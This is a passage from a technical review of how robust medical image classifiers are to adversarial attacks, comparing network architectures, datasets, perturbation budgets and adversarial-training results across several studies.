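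Medical images could well be an exception. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) found that small networks matched large ones on unaltered medical images. A ResNet-50 with 23.6 million learned parameters detected diabetic retinopathy on fundus photographs with an AUC of 0.964. A plain convolutional network with 1.1 million parameters reached 0.958, although it was much worse at classifying everyday photographs. If a diagnosis needs so little capacity, even a small network may have enough left for robustness.

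### A five-layer network that resisted attack

Rodriguez and colleagues base their advice on networks with standard training. All five had similar accuracies on unaltered images, between 95% and 97.5%, but very different ones under attack:

| Images | Attack | CBR-LargeT | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray (ε = 1) | FGSM | 88.83% | 24.63% | 15.13% | 5.77% | 9.37% |
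| | PGD | 88.37% | 15.07% | 7.10% | 0.43% | 0.83% |
| Dermoscopy (ε = 0.1) | FGSM | 92.80% | 66.30% | 49.37% | 53.23% | 49.10% |
| | PGD | 92.63% | 53.30% | 38.17% | 41.83% | 43.63% |
| Retinal OCT (ε = 2) | FGSM | 88.58% | 63.85% | 63.00% | 67.88% | 68.65% |
| | PGD | 78.35% | 55.85% | 35.23% | 37.98% | 36.13% |

*Average accuracy of standard-trained networks over ten runs in the experiments of Rodriguez and colleagues, with budgets in grey levels out of 255.*

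CBR-LargeT, the plain five-layer network, was by far the most robust on every dataset. Its lead on X-rays is much too large to be chance, since its accuracy under PGD varied by only about 2 points between runs. However, the researchers chose the budgets that most widely separated the best and worst networks, so the gaps would be smaller at other budgets.

Among the ResNets, the evidence that simpler networks do better is much weaker. ResNet-8 was the most accurate of them under PGD on all three datasets. But on dermoscopy, accuracy under PGD rose slightly from ResNet-20 to ResNet-50, and on OCT, ResNet-50 was the best ResNet under FGSM. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

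The perturbation budget for dermoscopy is a tenth of a grey level. Ordinary image files store only whole grey levels, so saving the image would erase such a change. The dermoscopy result shows how sensitive the networks are, but an outsider who submits an ordinary image file could not carry out that attack.

At such small budgets, choosing CBR-LargeT may have helped as much as adversarial training. On dermoscopy, none of the adversarially trained ResNets scored above 90% even on unaltered images, while CBR-LargeT scored 92.63% under attack at ε = 0.1. On X-rays, the adversarially trained ResNet-8 scored 94% on unaltered images and 82% under attack at a much larger budget, so its accuracy at ε = 1 was probably between the two. CBR-LargeT's 88% is within that range, and it lost no clean accuracy.

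### The explanation from saliency maps and decision boundaries

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that CBR-LargeT learned robust features and ResNet-50 nonrobust ones. CBR-LargeT's saliency maps hardly changed under attack, which they take as a sign of robustness. But some of ResNet-50's maps hardly changed either, and there they suggest that the network relied on nonrobust features. Unchanged maps therefore can't show which kind of features a network learned.

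They also point to ResNet-50's more complicated decision boundary. But the boundaries in their t-SNE plots come from a second classifier, which they fitted to the flattened points, including those of attacked images. This classifier labels each place on the plot according to the closest points, so its boundaries may differ in shape from the network's own.

### Does "complexity" mean depth or size?

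CBR-LargeT is the shallowest of the five networks but may also be the largest. Its five layers have 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, for a total of 8,532,480 parameters according to Raghu and colleagues, who designed it. That is about a third as many as in the ResNet-50 they used, which was designed for ImageNet.

Rodriguez and colleagues probably used a much smaller ResNet-50. They don't give parameter counts, but their depths of 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers all fit 6n + 2, the formula for a slimmer family that *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced for CIFAR-10. In that family, a 20-layer network has 0.27 million parameters and a 32-layer one has 0.46 million. The 50-layer version has 755,802, according to *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View* (2017).

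| Network | Layers | Likely parameters | X-ray accuracy, PGD at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBR-LargeT | 5 convolutional | 8.5 million | 88.37% |
| ResNet-8 | 8 | 0.08 million | 15.07% |
| ResNet-20 | 20 | 0.27 million | 7.10% |
| ResNet-32 | 32 | 0.46 million | 0.43% |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 0.76 million | 0.83% |

*Depth, size and robustness, if the ResNets belong to the CIFAR-10 family. The ResNet-8 count is extrapolated from the deeper versions.*

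If this inference is right, CBR-LargeT had 11 times as many parameters as ResNet-50 and over 100 times as many as ResNet-8. A hospital that followed the advice to choose the smallest network, and measured size by parameters, would then choose ResNet-8 and get a classifier much more vulnerable than CBR-LargeT. CBR-LargeT's robustness would also fit the view that larger networks are more robust, although the results for the ResNets would contradict it.

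Depth fits the X-ray results better, but the networks also differ in other ways. CBR-LargeT has larger filters than the 3 by 3 ones usual in ResNets, many more of them in its later layers, and no shortcuts. It also shrinks the image after every layer by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. Dong and colleagues describe an experiment by Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues in which replacing max pooling with average pooling made several medical classifiers much harder to attack.

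A better test would vary only one property at a time. Raghu and colleagues' designs are a good starting point because they include plain networks with 1.1, 2.1 and 8.5 million parameters. If the smallest of these resisted attacks as well as CBR-LargeT did, size would not be the explanation.

### Could it be gradient masking?

CBR-LargeT might also look robust only because the attacks couldn't get useful gradients from it. On X-rays and dermoscopy, PGD lowered its accuracy less than half a percentage point further than FGSM did. This could happen in a truly robust network, because the loss is often nearly linear within a small perturbation budget, so a single step does about as much damage as several. But it could also happen if the gradients were useless, since both attacks would fail.

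The OCT results make complete gradient masking less likely. PGD lowered accuracy on OCT by 10 points more than FGSM did, so the gradients from its extra steps must have helped the attack.

The choice of target also rules out one common cause, a gradient that vanishes because the model is too confident. This happened earlier when multiplying the two-pixel model's weights by 100 made the gradient of its loss for the true class zero. Rodriguez and colleagues instead lowered the loss for the wrong class. In the two-pixel model, that loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the true class. Its gradient is p times the weights, which is large when p is close to 1. A program that computes the loss directly from the logits would find the adversarial example in one step.

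Other forms of masking remain possible. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019), wider networks had smaller gradients and resisted gradient-based attacks better, but they were more vulnerable to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that causes an error. CBR-LargeT is wide, so its advantage might shrink under a similar attack. Rodriguez and colleagues tried only FGSM and PGD. A simple further test would be to attack CBR-LargeT with Square Attack, which needs no gradients, or with adversarial images computed on one of the ResNets.

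### Does the order survive adversarial training?

The researchers didn't adversarially train CBR-LargeT, so this study doesn't show whether it would keep its lead after such training. Among the adversarially trained ResNets, the smallest was the most robust on X-rays and dermoscopy, and the largest on OCT.

On X-rays and dermoscopy, the networks ranked in nearly the same order of robustness after adversarial training as after standard training. On OCT, the order changed completely. ResNet-8 led the other ResNets by at least 18 points under PGD after standard training but came last after adversarial training. The uneven clean accuracies on OCT suggest that the training runs may have gone badly, so this reversal is weak evidence about architecture. Still, it shows that a hospital can't safely predict which network will be most robust after adversarial training by attacking standard-trained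 ones.

The X-ray order also contradicts *Parametric Noise Injection*, where deeper residual networks were more robust. One possible reason is that Rodriguez and colleagues had only 5,863 X-rays in two classes, so extra layers may have increased overfitting without adding useful capacity. The weak attacks they used in training could also have affected each network differently.

### The 2025 dermoscopy benchmark

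Neethunath and colleagues compared five newer or more widely used networks on 3,297 dermoscopy images, 1,800 benign and 1,497 malignant. All five are convolutional:

- ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are standard designs for large-scale image classification.
- MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B2 are designed to need little computation.
- ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, the type of network behind modern language models.

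Each network was trained on 2,637 images, once in the standard way and once on adversarial examples from 10-step PGD with ε = 2/255. Both versions were then tested on the other 660 images under a PGD attack with ε = 4/255, twice the training budget. The PGD settings are sound because both attacks could reach the edge of the budget from any starting point.

| Network | Training | Clean | Clean F1 | Clean AUC | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack, reduced |
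|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 88.94% | 0.881 | 0.967 | 65.00% | 0.91% | 0.00% |
| | Adversarial | 60.15% | 0.360 | 0.452 | 82.73% | 66.21% | 27.88% |
| DenseNet-121 | Standard | 89.55% | 0.883 | 0.958 | 47.88% | 0.45% | 0.30% |
| | Adversarial | 70.15% | 0.532 | 0.673 | 85.61% | 64.70% | 46.97% |
| MobileNetV2 | Standard | 85.15% | 0.833 | 0.938 | 55.91% | 0.30% | 0.00% |
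| | Adversarial | 70.15% | 0.525 | 0.889 | 66.36% | 19.85% | 0.15% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | Standard | 88.03% | 0.870 | 0.954 | 56.36% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| | Adversarial | 46.52% | 0.586 | 0.393 | 80.76% | 46.06% | 7.42% |
| ConvNeXt | Standard | 87.73% | 0.873 | 0.964 | 61.67% | 15.15% | 12.73% |
| | Adversarial | 82.27% | 0.818 | 0.920 | 81.21% | 78.64% | 73.79% |

*Results of Neethunath and colleagues on dermoscopy at a test budget of 4/255.*

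ConvNeXt appears to perform best by a wide margin. After adversarial training, it correctly classified 82.27% of unaltered images and 73.79% of images under the strongest attack, while MobileNetV2 correctly classified only one of the 660 attacked images. Neethunath and colleagues conclude that architecture determines how well a network can be defended, and that designs optimised for speed are exceptionally hard to defend.

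### Why most of the adversarial rows can't be trusted

Three of the five adversarially trained networks fail a basic check because they scored higher on FGSM images than on unaltered ones. ResNet-50 scored 60.15% on unaltered images and 82.73% on FGSM images, DenseNet-121 scored 70.15% and 85.61%, and EfficientNet-B2 scored 46.52% and 80.76%. ResNet-50 also scored higher under PGD than on unaltered images.

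The clean results are themselves suspicious. A classifier that always answered "benign" would be about 55% accurate, which is better than EfficientNet-B2. ResNet-50's clean AUC of 0.452 means it ranked malignant lesions below benign ones slightly more often than not.

The F1 score, which combines missed cancers and false alarms, makes it possible to work out how the networks failed. It equals

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + errors)

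where TP is the number of malignant lesions that the network finds. ResNet-50 made 263 errors on 660 images, so an F1 of 0.360 means that it found 74 malignant lesions, out of about 300 in the test set. EfficientNet-B2 had the opposite problem. It found 250 of them, but also called about 300 of the 360 benign lesions malignant.

Simple misprints are unlikely, because every accuracy in the table matches a whole number of images out of 660, and the F1 scores also give whole numbers of malignant lesions. The faults are more likely to be in the training or testing, and there are at least two plausible causes.

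One possible explanation is label leaking, in which the network infers the diagnosis from the perturbation. ResNet-50 barely distinguished malignant from benign on unaltered images, so the information behind its 82.73% accuracy under FGSM must have come from somewhere else. Label leaking would also explain why its accuracy fell to 27.88% under AutoAttack, whose perturbations follow a different pattern.

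Another possible cause is batch normalisation. Unaltered images could score worse if the stored averages suited only attacked images, or if one test used them and the other mistakenly used the current batch's averages. This would explain why results look normal for ConvNeXt, the only one of the five networks that doesn't use batch normalisation. MobileNetV2's results also fit. It still ranked unaltered lesions well (AUC 0.889) but found only 109 of the 300 malignant ones, as if its scores had all shifted towards "benign".

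Both causes could have contributed. Someone could separate them by retesting the saved networks with the same normalisation for clean and attacked images, and by computing the attack from the network's own prediction instead of the true label.

### What the benchmark still supports

ConvNeXt's accuracy falls in the expected order and without large jumps, from 82.27% on unaltered images to 81.21% under FGSM, 78.64% under PGD and 73.79% under AutoAttack. These results are good evidence that at least one modern network can become fairly robust to changes of 4 grey levels in dermoscopy images.

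The last figure is still an upper bound. Neethunath and colleagues ran two of AutoAttack's four attacks, the automatic version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss and Square Attack. The DLR loss is undefined for two classes, so they had a good reason to leave out the attack that uses it, but they could have included FAB. The margin of sampling error is about ±3.4 points. They trained each network only once, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

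ConvNeXt's loss of clean accuracy, which they call minor, looks larger when counted in missed cancers. By the same calculation from the F1 scores, the standard network missed about 21 of 300 malignant lesions, and the adversarially trained one missed about 38. False alarms rose from about 60 to 79.

The benchmark doesn't show that ConvNeXt leads because of its design. If a fault in training or testing caused the other networks to fail, ConvNeXt's 27-point lead over DenseNet-121 is weak evidence about architecture. The published settings also omit the size of ConvNeXt and whether the networks started from pretrained weights. Starting weights can matter with so few images. When Raghu and colleagues trained on 5,000 fundus photographs, pretraining raised ResNet-50's AUC from 0.922 to 0.946, but CBR-LargeT's only from 0.936 to 0.939.

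The proposed explanation for the mobile networks' weak results does not hold up well either. Neethunath and colleagues suspect depthwise separable convolutions, which save computation by filtering each feature map separately and then combining the results. But ConvNeXt also filters each feature map separately. The researchers suggest that its larger filters, 7 by 7 pixels, helped. CBR-LargeT has filters of the same size, so filter size would be worth testing on its own. The two networks differ in almost every other respect, though, and two examples from separate studies could easily be a coincidence.

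### Wide-ResNet and MobileNetV2

Experiments by Dong and colleagues suggest that adversarial training can defend MobileNetV2, which has roughly 2 million parameters. They trained it at 8/255 on dermoscopy images in three classes and compared it with Wide-ResNet-28-10 (roughly 36 million parameters), a 28-layer residual network with ten times the usual number of filters. The table also includes the ResNet-18 from their main experiment (roughly 11 million parameters).

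| Training | MobileNetV2, clean | MobileNetV2, AutoAttack | Wide-ResNet, clean | Wide-ResNet, AutoAttack | ResNet-18, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.3% | 0.0% | 69.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| PGD | 50.6% | 23.2% | 62.4% | 31.8% | 20.9% |
| TRADES | 51.3% | 23.7% | 63.1% | 32.3% | 12.7% |
| MART | 49.2% | 25.3% | 61.8% | 33.8% | 14.0% |
| MPAdvT | 52.8% | 25.5% | 63.7% | 34.0% | 22.5% |
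| HAT | 53.7% | 27.3% | 65.2% | 34.7% | 12.5% |

*Accuracy on three-class dermoscopy at 8/255 in the experiments of Dong and colleagues.*

MobileNetV2 kept 23% to 27% accuracy under AutoAttack, at twice the budget that made Neethunath and colleagues' version get almost everything wrong. The tasks differ, and they trained at only half their test budget, which would have made their network less robust. But the contrast is strong evidence that MobileNetV2 can be defended.

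Wide-ResNet was 7 to 9 points more robust than MobileNetV2 with every training method. It was also 11 to 13 points more accurate on unaltered images, which may explain much of its lead under attack. On fundus photographs, its lead under attack was larger, at 14 to 18 points, and slightly exceeded its lead on unaltered images with four of the five methods.

The larger network lost more clean accuracy than the smaller one. With ordinary PGD training, Wide-ResNet lost 7.2 points on dermoscopy and MobileNetV2 lost 6.7. On fundus photographs, they lost 5.8 and 3.6 points. A hospital that can afford the larger network would still get a more accurate classifier in both conditions.

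ResNet-18 doesn't fit the claim that robustness increases with capacity. It has about five times as many parameters as MobileNetV2, but it was less robust on dermoscopy with all five training methods. With PGD training, the gap of 2.3 points could be due to chance, but with TRADES, MART and HAT it was 11 to 15 points. On fundus photographs, ResNet-18 was more robust with three methods and less robust with two. The strong correlation that Dong and colleagues describe therefore comes from comparing one very large network with one small one, and the results for ResNet-18, the intermediate network, weaken it.

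### Transformers and pretrained medical models

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches, for example 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. In each layer, every patch can exchange information with every other, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood at a time. Neethunath and colleagues point out that pure transformers usually need large datasets, which is one reason to pretrain them on many images before adapting them to a medical task.

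Dong and colleagues tested such a model on chest X-rays. Their model was a version of CLIP, which learns to match images with text. It was built on a vision transformer and pretrained on radiology data. They continued its training on attacked X-rays from the MIMIC dataset, then tested it on three other datasets without further training.

The comparison covered three methods of adversarial training. TeCoA trains the model to match an attacked image with the correct text. PMG-FT does the same but also keeps the outputs close to those of the original model. FARE needs no labels and trains the model to represent an attacked image as the original model represented the unaltered image.

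| Test data | Images | TeCoA | PMG-FT | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | Unaltered | 0.674 | 0.692 | 0.702 |
| | Under PGD | 0.526 | 0.538 | 0.541 |
| CheXpert | Unaltered | 0.857 | 0.850 | 0.866 |
| | Under PGD | 0.685 | 0.688 | 0.694 |
| PadChest | Unaltered | 0.602 | 0.619 | 0.627 |
| | Under PGD | 0.483 | 0.495 | 0.505 |

*AUC of the medical CLIP model on datasets it had not trained on, in the experiments of Dong and colleagues.*

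Dong and colleagues are too generous in concluding that the model's robustness generalises effectively to new datasets. Under attack, the model still ranked patients moderately well on CheXpert, but it did little better than guessing on ChestX-ray14 and no better than guessing on PadChest. PadChest is an especially hard test, with 192 findings, many of them rare, and the model did poorly on them even without an attack.

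The results also don't show what adversarial training contributed. The comparison includes no version of the model trained without it, so readers can't calculate the gain under attack or the loss on unaltered X-rays.

The perturbation budget matters just as much for judging the transformer, and Dong and colleagues don't state it for this test. If they used 8/255, their usual maximum, FARE's 0.541 on ChestX-ray14 is impressive, because they had trained their ResNet-18 on that dataset at the same budget and it scored only 0.355. If they used 4/255, the ResNet-18's score is almost the same, at 0.531. Even at 8/255, the transformer's advantage could come from its pretraining on radiology data instead of its architecture. Giving a convolutional network the same pretraining and adversarial training would separate the two effects.

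## Why do results differ between datasets?

Results differ between datasets largely because studies that change the images usually also change the perturbation budget, image size, number of classes or training method. The number and balance of the classes clearly affect the scores, and image size probably does. The two main comparisons used to argue that medical classifiers are more fragile than classifiers of everyday photographs don't establish it, though many researchers think it's true.

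### Are medical classifiers more fragile?

Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2018 that medicine may be "uniquely susceptible" to adversarial attacks, for technical and financial reasons. Joel, Umrao and colleagues tested the technical claim in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models* (2021). They trained networks with the same 16-layer convolutional design, VGG16, on three kinds of cancer image and two non-medical datasets. The medical networks had to recognise cancer in 2,600 lung nodules on CT, 1,696 breast lesions on mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions on MRI. A journal version of the study followed, *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2022).

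| PGD budget | CT | Mammography | MRI | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.41% | 76.43% | 93.64% | 99.13% | 86.13% |
| 0.26/255 (0.001) | 41.84% | 45.36% | 61.36% | 99.06% | 85.29% |
| 0.5/255 (0.002) | 26.92% | 27.68% | 24.32% | 99.05% | 81.93% |
| 1/255 (0.004) | 25.64% | 23.93% | 6.36% | 99.01% | 71.90% |
| 1.5/255 (0.006) | 25.64% | 23.57% | 6.36% | 98.92% | 59.98% |

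*Accuracy of standard-trained VGG16 networks in the preprint by Joel and colleagues, assuming pixels from 0 to 1.*

At a budget of 1/255, the attack made classifiers mislabel most medical images but few everyday ones. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* repeats the three medical figures for this budget as evidence that medical networks are less stable. The budget's scale is slightly uncertain, because the preprint gives a pixel range of 0 to 1 for the attack but also mentions rescaling pixels to unit variance. If the attack was applied to rescaled pixels, the same budget could allow a different change in grey levels for each dataset.

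The lowest accuracies under attack reflect only how many mistakes each network made on unaltered images, so they don't show that MRI is by far the most fragile of the three. The lowest MRI accuracy, 6.36%, is exactly 100% minus the clean accuracy of 93.64%, and the lowest mammography accuracy, 23.57%, is exactly 100% minus 76.43%. The attack must have reversed every answer, so it corrected the wrong ones. This happens when an attack pushes each image away from the network's own answer instead of the true label. If the attack had left the mistakes alone, both accuracies would have fallen to zero.

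At the smallest budget, MRI was actually the most resistant. If right and wrong answers are equally easy to reverse, the share of reversed answers is

(clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / (2 × clean accuracy − 1)

At 0.26/255, this comes to 66% for CT, 59% for mammography and 37% for MRI.

Joel and colleagues also looked for the fifth of the test images whose predicted diagnosis was easiest to change. Finding them took a perturbation budget of 0.06 to 0.08 grey levels on mammograms and CT, but 0.15 on MRI. With these images removed, accuracy on unaltered images rose to 81.31% on CT, 80.13% on mammograms and 98.82% on MRI. On MRI, the most fragile fifth therefore contained about 85% of all the errors. Images that are easy to attack are often ones the network tends to misclassify even without an attack, so a dataset with many borderline cases will look fragile whatever the image type.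 Joel and colleagues suggest sending easily attacked images to a radiologist.

### Does image size explain the gap?

The medical images in this comparison were much larger than the everyday ones. CT and MRI images were 224 by 224 pixels and mammograms 116 by 116, while MNIST and CIFAR-10 images were only 32 by 32. An attack's effect on a linear model grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so attacking a 224 by 224 image takes only a seventh of the budget needed for a 32 by 32 image. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) also reports theoretical arguments that a large number of input values can limit the robustness of any classifier.

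This rule can be applied to the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%:

| Dataset | Image width | Budget for 50% accuracy | Equivalent at 32 by 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | 224 | 0.33/255 | 2.3/255 |
| CT | 224 | 0.19/255 | 1.4/255 |
| Mammography | 116 | 0.22/255 | 0.8/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | Over 2.6/255 | Over 2.6/255 |
| MNIST | 32 | Over 18/255 | Over 18/255 |

*Budgets for the medical images are interpolated from the results of Joel and colleagues.*

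Image size could account for almost all of the gap between MRI and CIFAR-10. CT and mammography still look more fragile after correcting for image size, but those networks started at about 76% accuracy and so had less accuracy to lose. MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ by a factor of about seven, although both contain small, non-medical images. Image content therefore matters, but the differences don't neatly separate medical images from everyday ones.

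The correction is approximate because neighbouring pixels in real images are correlated and networks aren't linear. A direct test would be to train the same network on the same scans at several resolutions and attack each version with the same budget.

### Sharp loss surfaces and texture

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) attacked ResNet-50 classifiers of medical images using PGD with a budget of 1/255. Accuracy fell from 91.0% on fundus photographs, 94.0% on chest X-rays and 87.6% on dermoscopy images to below 0.5% on all three. They write that attacks on everyday photographs often require a budget of more than 8/255. Image size can't explain this gap, because the medical images were as large as those used for ImageNet.

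However, the figure for photographs comes from another study, which used targeted attacks. A targeted attack on ImageNet must produce one particular answer out of 1,000, whereas Ma and colleagues counted any error in a two-class task. Their comparison therefore uses images of the same size but attacks with different goals, while Joel and colleagues used the same attack on images of different sizes. A fair test would hold both constant, for example by comparing pneumonia and normal X-rays with two classes of photograph at the same resolution.

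The X-ray classifier was also poor. Despite an accuracy of 94%, its AUC on unaltered images was only 0.61, so it ranked sick and healthy patients little better than chance.

Ma and colleagues offer two explanations for the fragility they found. One is the complex texture of medical images. In their examples, a larger part of some medical images strongly influenced the output, which gives an attacker more places to exploit. They admit this is only a partial answer, since many photographs have complex textures too.

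The main explanation in "Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems" is that networks designed for ImageNet are too complex for medical tasks. In the middle layers of ResNet-50, medical images produced much simpler patterns than photographs did. The study also changed the pixels of each image in two directions, one computed from the network itself and one from separately trained networks, by up to 8/255 in each direction. The loss rose very steeply around the medical images but stayed almost flat around the photographs. The study concludes that an overly complex network creates a sharp loss surface, which makes the network easy to attack.

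A sharp loss surface is weak evidence that a network is easy to fool, because the steepness of the loss also depends on how confident the network is. The two-pixel model with weights 100 times as large was far more confident but no easier to fool. The medical networks were trained for 300 epochs, and their loss surfaces may have been sharp simply because the networks were very confident. Ma and colleagues also didn't train a smaller network to see whether it resisted attacks better.

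Xu and colleagues compared networks of different depths on melanoma images. Under PGD at 4/255, accuracy was 36% for ResNet-50, 25% for ResNet-101 and 15% for ResNet-152. This supports the idea that excess depth makes a standard-trained network easier to attack. The same might happen with photographs, so the result doesn't show that medical images are special.

### How standardised the images are

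Another possible cause, mentioned by Joel and colleagues, is that medical images are highly standardised, so a small perturbation may move an image far from the normal range of features inside the network. Chest X-rays, for example, usually show the same anatomy from the same angle, while photographs of dogs vary widely.

The best evidence for this comes from attempts to detect attacks. Ma and colleagues trained detectors to tell altered images from unaltered ones by their features inside the network. One, a kernel density detector, measures how closely an image's features resemble those of training images in the same class. Its AUC was above 0.99 for all four attacks on all three medical datasets. On everyday photographs, such detectors often score below 0.80 against some attacks.

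Altered medical images are thus easy to detect, as one would expect if normal ones are very similar. But this doesn't show that standardisation makes the diagnosis easier to change. The attacks also weren't designed to avoid detection, so the AUCs are weak evidence of how well the detector would catch an attacker who knows about it.

A detector based on distances between neighbouring images recognised FGSM attacks with an AUC of 0.94 on fundus photographs, 0.78 on X-rays and 0.65 on dermoscopy. These differences are hard to interpret. Skin photographs may be the least standardised of the three, but the dermoscopy detector also had by far the smallest training set, with 426 images before alteration compared with 8,515 for fundus photographs.

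### More classes, more ways to be wrong

Ma and colleagues tested the effect of the number of classes more directly. They started with X-rays labelled "no finding" or "pneumothorax", then added masses as a third class and nodules as a fourth.

| Attack at 0.3/255 | Two classes | Three classes | Four classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.99% | 90.01% | 84.26% |
| FGSM | 16.26% | 10.07% | 3.01% |
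| PGD | 0.56% | 0.30% | 0.08% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.49% | 1.84% | 0.17% |

*Accuracy on chest X-rays in the experiments of Ma and colleagues.*

Clean accuracy also fell as classes were added, but that explains only part of the decline in accuracy under FGSM. Accuracy under FGSM was 17% of clean accuracy with two classes, 11% with three and 4% with four. Each added class gives an untargeted attacker another wrong label that counts as a success. The networks had almost no robustness to PGD in all three cases, so the experiment doesn't show how the number of classes affects an adversarially trained network.

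Xu and colleagues concluded the opposite, that attacks affect a two-class melanoma classifier more than a multi-class retinopathy one. Their evidence is that attacks changed the melanoma classifier's diagnosis 71.2% of the time and the retinopathy classifier's 69.0% of the time. The two classifiers also differed in architecture and image type, so this result doesn't outweigh that of Ma and colleagues.

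### What adversarial training recovered on CT, mammography and MRI

Joel and colleagues defended their networks by training them on batches in which half the images were unaltered and half were generated by 7-step PGD. They state that accuracy under attack rose by 42.9 points on CT, 35.7 on mammography and 73.2 on MRI. But the accuracies they print alongside, for a budget of 0.5/255, give gains of only 40.8 points on CT and 62.9 on MRI. The larger figures are probably the highest gains at any budget.

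| | Mammography | CT | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images, approximately | 1,130 | 1,730 | 2,670 |
| Training budget | 0.5/255 | 0.8/255 | 1/255 |
| Standard network, unaltered | 76.4% | 75.4% | 93.6% |
| Standard network, PGD at 0.5/255 | 27.7% | 26.9% | 24.3% |
| Adversarially trained, PGD at 0.5/255 | 63.4% | 67.7% | 87.2% |
| Share of the lost accuracy recovered | 73% | 84% | 91% |

*Results of Joel and colleagues. The training set sizes and the last row are calculated from their figures.*

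MRI recovered the most accuracy and mammography the least, but the type of scan may not be the reason. The MRI network was trained on the most images and with the largest perturbation budget, twice the one used in the test, while the mammography network had the fewest images and the smallest budget. MRI also had the highest clean accuracy, so it had the most to regain. Because all these factors favored MRI, three datasets aren't enough to separate their effects.

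The perturbation size used in training strongly affected the results. Too small a perturbation limited the gain in robustness, while one above a certain threshold stopped the network from learning, leaving it inaccurate on both unaltered and attacked images. This may be why Joel and colleagues used a different size for each dataset, which makes sense for building a good classifier but makes the datasets harder to compare. Their tables also omit the adversarially trained networks' accuracy on unaltered images, so they don't show which kind of scan had the largest loss of accuracy.

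### One perturbation for every image

*Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto, 2021) found that adversarial retraining helped in very few cases against universal perturbations, which are single fixed patterns that fool a network on most images. An attacker can compute such a pattern once and add it to any scan, instead of running PGD on each one.

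To build the pattern, their program starts with no change and goes through the training images. It adds small FGSM perturbations as it goes and keeps the total within a limit. They measured success by the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted class changes, and tried to defend an Inception V3 network (a convolutional design) in five rounds:

1. Compute ten universal perturbations against the current network.
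2. Add one of them, chosen at random, to each image in half of the training set.
3. Train for five epochs on the mixture.
4. Compute a new universal perturbation against the updated network and measure its fooling rate on test images.

| Images | Classes | Typical change per pixel, in grey levels | Fooled by random noise | Fooled before retraining | Fooled after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
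| Retinal OCT | 4 | 3.0 | 1.0% | 70.2% | 13.1% |
| Chest X-ray | 2 | 5.5 | 2.4% | 81.7% | 46.7% |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 6.6 | 14.1% | 92.2% | 82.1% |

*Fooling rates in the experiments of Hirano and colleagues. The change per pixel is calculated from their L2 limits, counting one value per pixel for greyscale images and three for colour.*

Retraining seems to work well on OCT, partly on X-rays and hardly at all on skin lesions, but the perturbations also get larger in that order. The OCT perturbation was the smallest even though Hirano and colleagues set its limit at 6% of the average image's L2 norm, compared with 4% for the other two, because OCT scans have a much smaller norm.

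The X-ray result was worse than it looks, because the retrained network called most attacked X-rays normal. On a test set with equal numbers of pneumonia and normal images, such a network is right about half the time, so retraining only took it from mostly wrong to little better than guessing. On OCT, the network still diagnosed macular oedema in about 40% of healthy eyes, which accounts for most of the remaining 13.1%.

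The number of classes and their balance also limit the fooling rate. A pattern that sends every image to one class can fool the classifier on at most 50% of images with two balanced classes and 75% with four. In 13 of 14 tests on OCT with different architectures and norms, the fooling rate was between 69% and 75%, close to the four-class limit. The skin images had seven very unequal classes. Only 39 of the 3,015 test images showed dermatofibroma, a benign growth, so a pattern that sent every image to that class would fool the classifier on almost 99% of them. Hirano and colleagues suspect that this imbalance made the skin classifier more vulnerable.

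A second experiment used attacks meant to produce one chosen diagnosis and halved the perturbation limits for X-rays and skin lesions. Before retraining, these attacks succeeded about 95% of the time. Retraining reduced their success rate to 25% on OCT and 50% on X-rays, the levels expected without an attack. On skin lesions, the rate fell to about 30%, still well above the expected 10%. The X-ray result suggests that retraining can work on X-rays when the perturbation is smaller, although the attack's different goal may also have contributed.

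### Why this doesn't contradict the gains from PGD

Retraining on universal perturbations is a much weaker defense than PGD-based adversarial training, which computes a new perturbation for each image. Each round of retraining used only ten universal perturbations, so the network could learn to resist those ten and remain vulnerable to others.

Attacks pushed most skin images towards actinic keratosis, a precancerous growth, in the third round, benign keratosis in the fourth and melanoma in the fifth. This suggests that each round fixed one weakness while another remained or appeared. The FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a similar weakness.

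Accuracy on unaltered test images did not change, which also suggests that the defence was weak. If the network had stopped using nonrobust features, it would probably have lost some of that accuracy.

Joel and colleagues also attribute the mixed results in the literature to differences in training, such as whether the attacks were single-step or iterative. A PGD-trained network learns to withstand changes within the perturbation budget, including universal perturbations. Hirano and colleagues' results therefore show that their form of retraining is a poor defence against large universal perturbations, but not that PGD training fails on X-rays or skin lesions.

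### Fourteen labels at once

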